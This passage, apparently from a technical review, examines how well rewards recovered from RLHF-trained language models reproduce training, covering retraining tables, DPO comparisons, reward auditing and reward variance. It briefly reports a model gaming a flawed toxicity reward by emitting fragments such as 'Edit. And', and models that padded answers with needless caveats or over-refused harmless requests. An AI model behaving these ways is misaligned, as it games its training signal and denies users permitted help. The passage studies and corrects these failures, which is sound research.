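A learned reward can match the true one on average and still differ where it most influences training. Beigi and colleagues therefore also trained the original model again with the same settings, this time on the learned reward, and compared the result with the expert. The true-reward gap in the table is the expert's average true reward minus the new model's. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer to the expert's, so 50% means the two models did equally well.

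| Reward model | Pearson | Spearman | KL from expert | True-reward gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.021 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.025 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.028 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.034 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The new models also scored within about half a point of the experts on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

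All five measures ranked the reward models in the same order. Two unrelated rankings of five items would match exactly only once in 120 times, so correlation was a good guide here, unlike in the maze experiments. One likely reason is that the penalty kept the new models close to the answers that the reward came from.

The paper reports that the new models recovered 96–99% of the gain from RLHF. Its comparison with other methods suggests slightly less:

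| Model | KL from expert | True reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Copying the expert's answers | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the learned reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50.0% |

The expert gained 2.40 over the original model and the retrained model gained 2.26, or 94% of that. This is still a good result.

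The KL divergence of 0.024 is less impressive than it looks, because the original model's is only 0.0458, so about half the distance to the expert remains. The units are also unclear. If 0.0458 were the divergence between whole answers, the original model would be similar enough to the expert to win at least 35% of their comparisons, but it won 18.2%. The figures may be averages per token, or a decimal point may be misplaced, since the appendix gives the same result as 0.021 in one table and 0.21 in another.

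Direct preference optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues' method, did better on every measure. It trains the model to favour the expert's answers over the original model's, without a separate reward network. Someone who only wants to reproduce the expert doesn't need IR³, but Beigi and colleagues want a reward they can take apart and inspect.

The reward's scale also matters, because the network learns R/β instead of R. With β = 0.1, the learned reward is ten times too large, and training on it with the same β would push the model much further from π₀ than the original training did. Researchers can avoid this by rescaling the reward or by adjusting the penalty during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

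Two related studies used toxicity classifiers as the true reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from small language models that RLHF had made less toxic. They saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of training, and eight of the saved rewards classified text about equally well despite giving very different scores. For a model with 70 million parameters, RLHF had cut the rate of toxic answers from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on a recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. For a larger model, RLHF had cut the rate from 23.7% to 22.2%, and training on a recovered reward cut it to 22.3%. The larger model is a weak test because RLHF had barely changed it.

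In the other study, retraining exposed a bad reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) inferred a probability distribution over rewards and updated it in five rounds, each with new data. In one comparison, single-round inference ordered 76.0% of pairs correctly and five-round inference 75.2%. But when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Training on the rewards from later rounds gave fluent answers and about as little toxicity as training on the true reward. The single-round result suggests that pairwise accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the first reward.

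### A training signal, not human values

In all these experiments the "true" reward is a reward model or classifier. A high score shows that the method recovered the signal that shaped the language model, but not that this signal reflects what people value. If a reward model rates long answers higher regardless of quality, a faithful reconstruction will too.

To audit a model, Beigi and colleagues split the learned reward into thousands of simpler features and looked for those that contributed unusually large amounts to the scores of known bad answers. In a model that had learned to pad its answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. They could then penalise such features and retrain the model. In a model that refused too much, this cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals rose slightly. The procedure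 needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so it works best on problems that someone has already noticed.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still be poor for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low *reward variance*, which is how much the reward varies among the current model's answers to the same prompt.

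An example with two answers shows why. If the model gives the first with probability p, the training gradient is p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards. With p = 0.5, rewards of 1 and 0 give a gradient of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.005. Both pairs of rewards rank the answers in the same order, but training starts 50 times more slowly with the second pair. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward raised to the power −1/3. As the variance approaches zero, the time grows without limit, even for a perfectly accurate reward.

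Multiplying the whole reward by a large number raises the variance but also amplifies the noise in the gradient, and in preliminary experiments it made no difference to the pattern. A pooled correlation doesn't reveal the problem either. In the four-answer example, suppose the learned rewards are 0 and 0.01 for the first prompt and 10 and 10.01 for the second. They order both pairs correctly and have a Pearson correlation of 0.995 with the true reward, but they separate the answers to each prompt by only a hundredth of the true difference. With β = 1, even training to completion would raise the better answer's share only from 50% to about 50.25%, instead of the 73% that the true reward would give.

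Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, and made a sixth by squeezing the true reward's values together without changing their order. After putting all six on a common scale, they trained the language model on each. The squeezed reward was 100% accurate but had a variance of only 0.111. It raised the true reward much more slowly than learned rewards that ordered about two thirds of the model's own answers correctly and had variances of around 0.6. Across the six, the increase in true reward after one pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the increase, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which was designed to show the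 effect of low variance.

The accuracy of a learned reward matters more as training continues. Some learned rewards outperformed the true reward at first, but with longer training their gains levelled off earlier than the true reward's and could reverse.

Some errors in the reward can even improve training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives an example in which the true reward is 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all the rest. If the model starts out giving the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training on the true reward first makes it favor the mediocre answer, and then progress stalls. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 lets the model move straight to the best answer. With eight bad answers, that change reduces the correlation with the true reward to 0.71. The paper also adjusted pairwise accuracy to ignore errors that are probably harmless.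 The adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, but its rank correlation with them across 13 reward models stayed below 0.4.

The best reward also depends on the model being trained. Razin and colleagues found that different public reward models worked best for different language models, because a reward may separate one model's typical answers well but barely separate another's. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results after RLHF. But performance dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. Beigi and colleagues retrained the same model that their experts had started from, so their results don't show that the recovered rewards would work as well for a different model.
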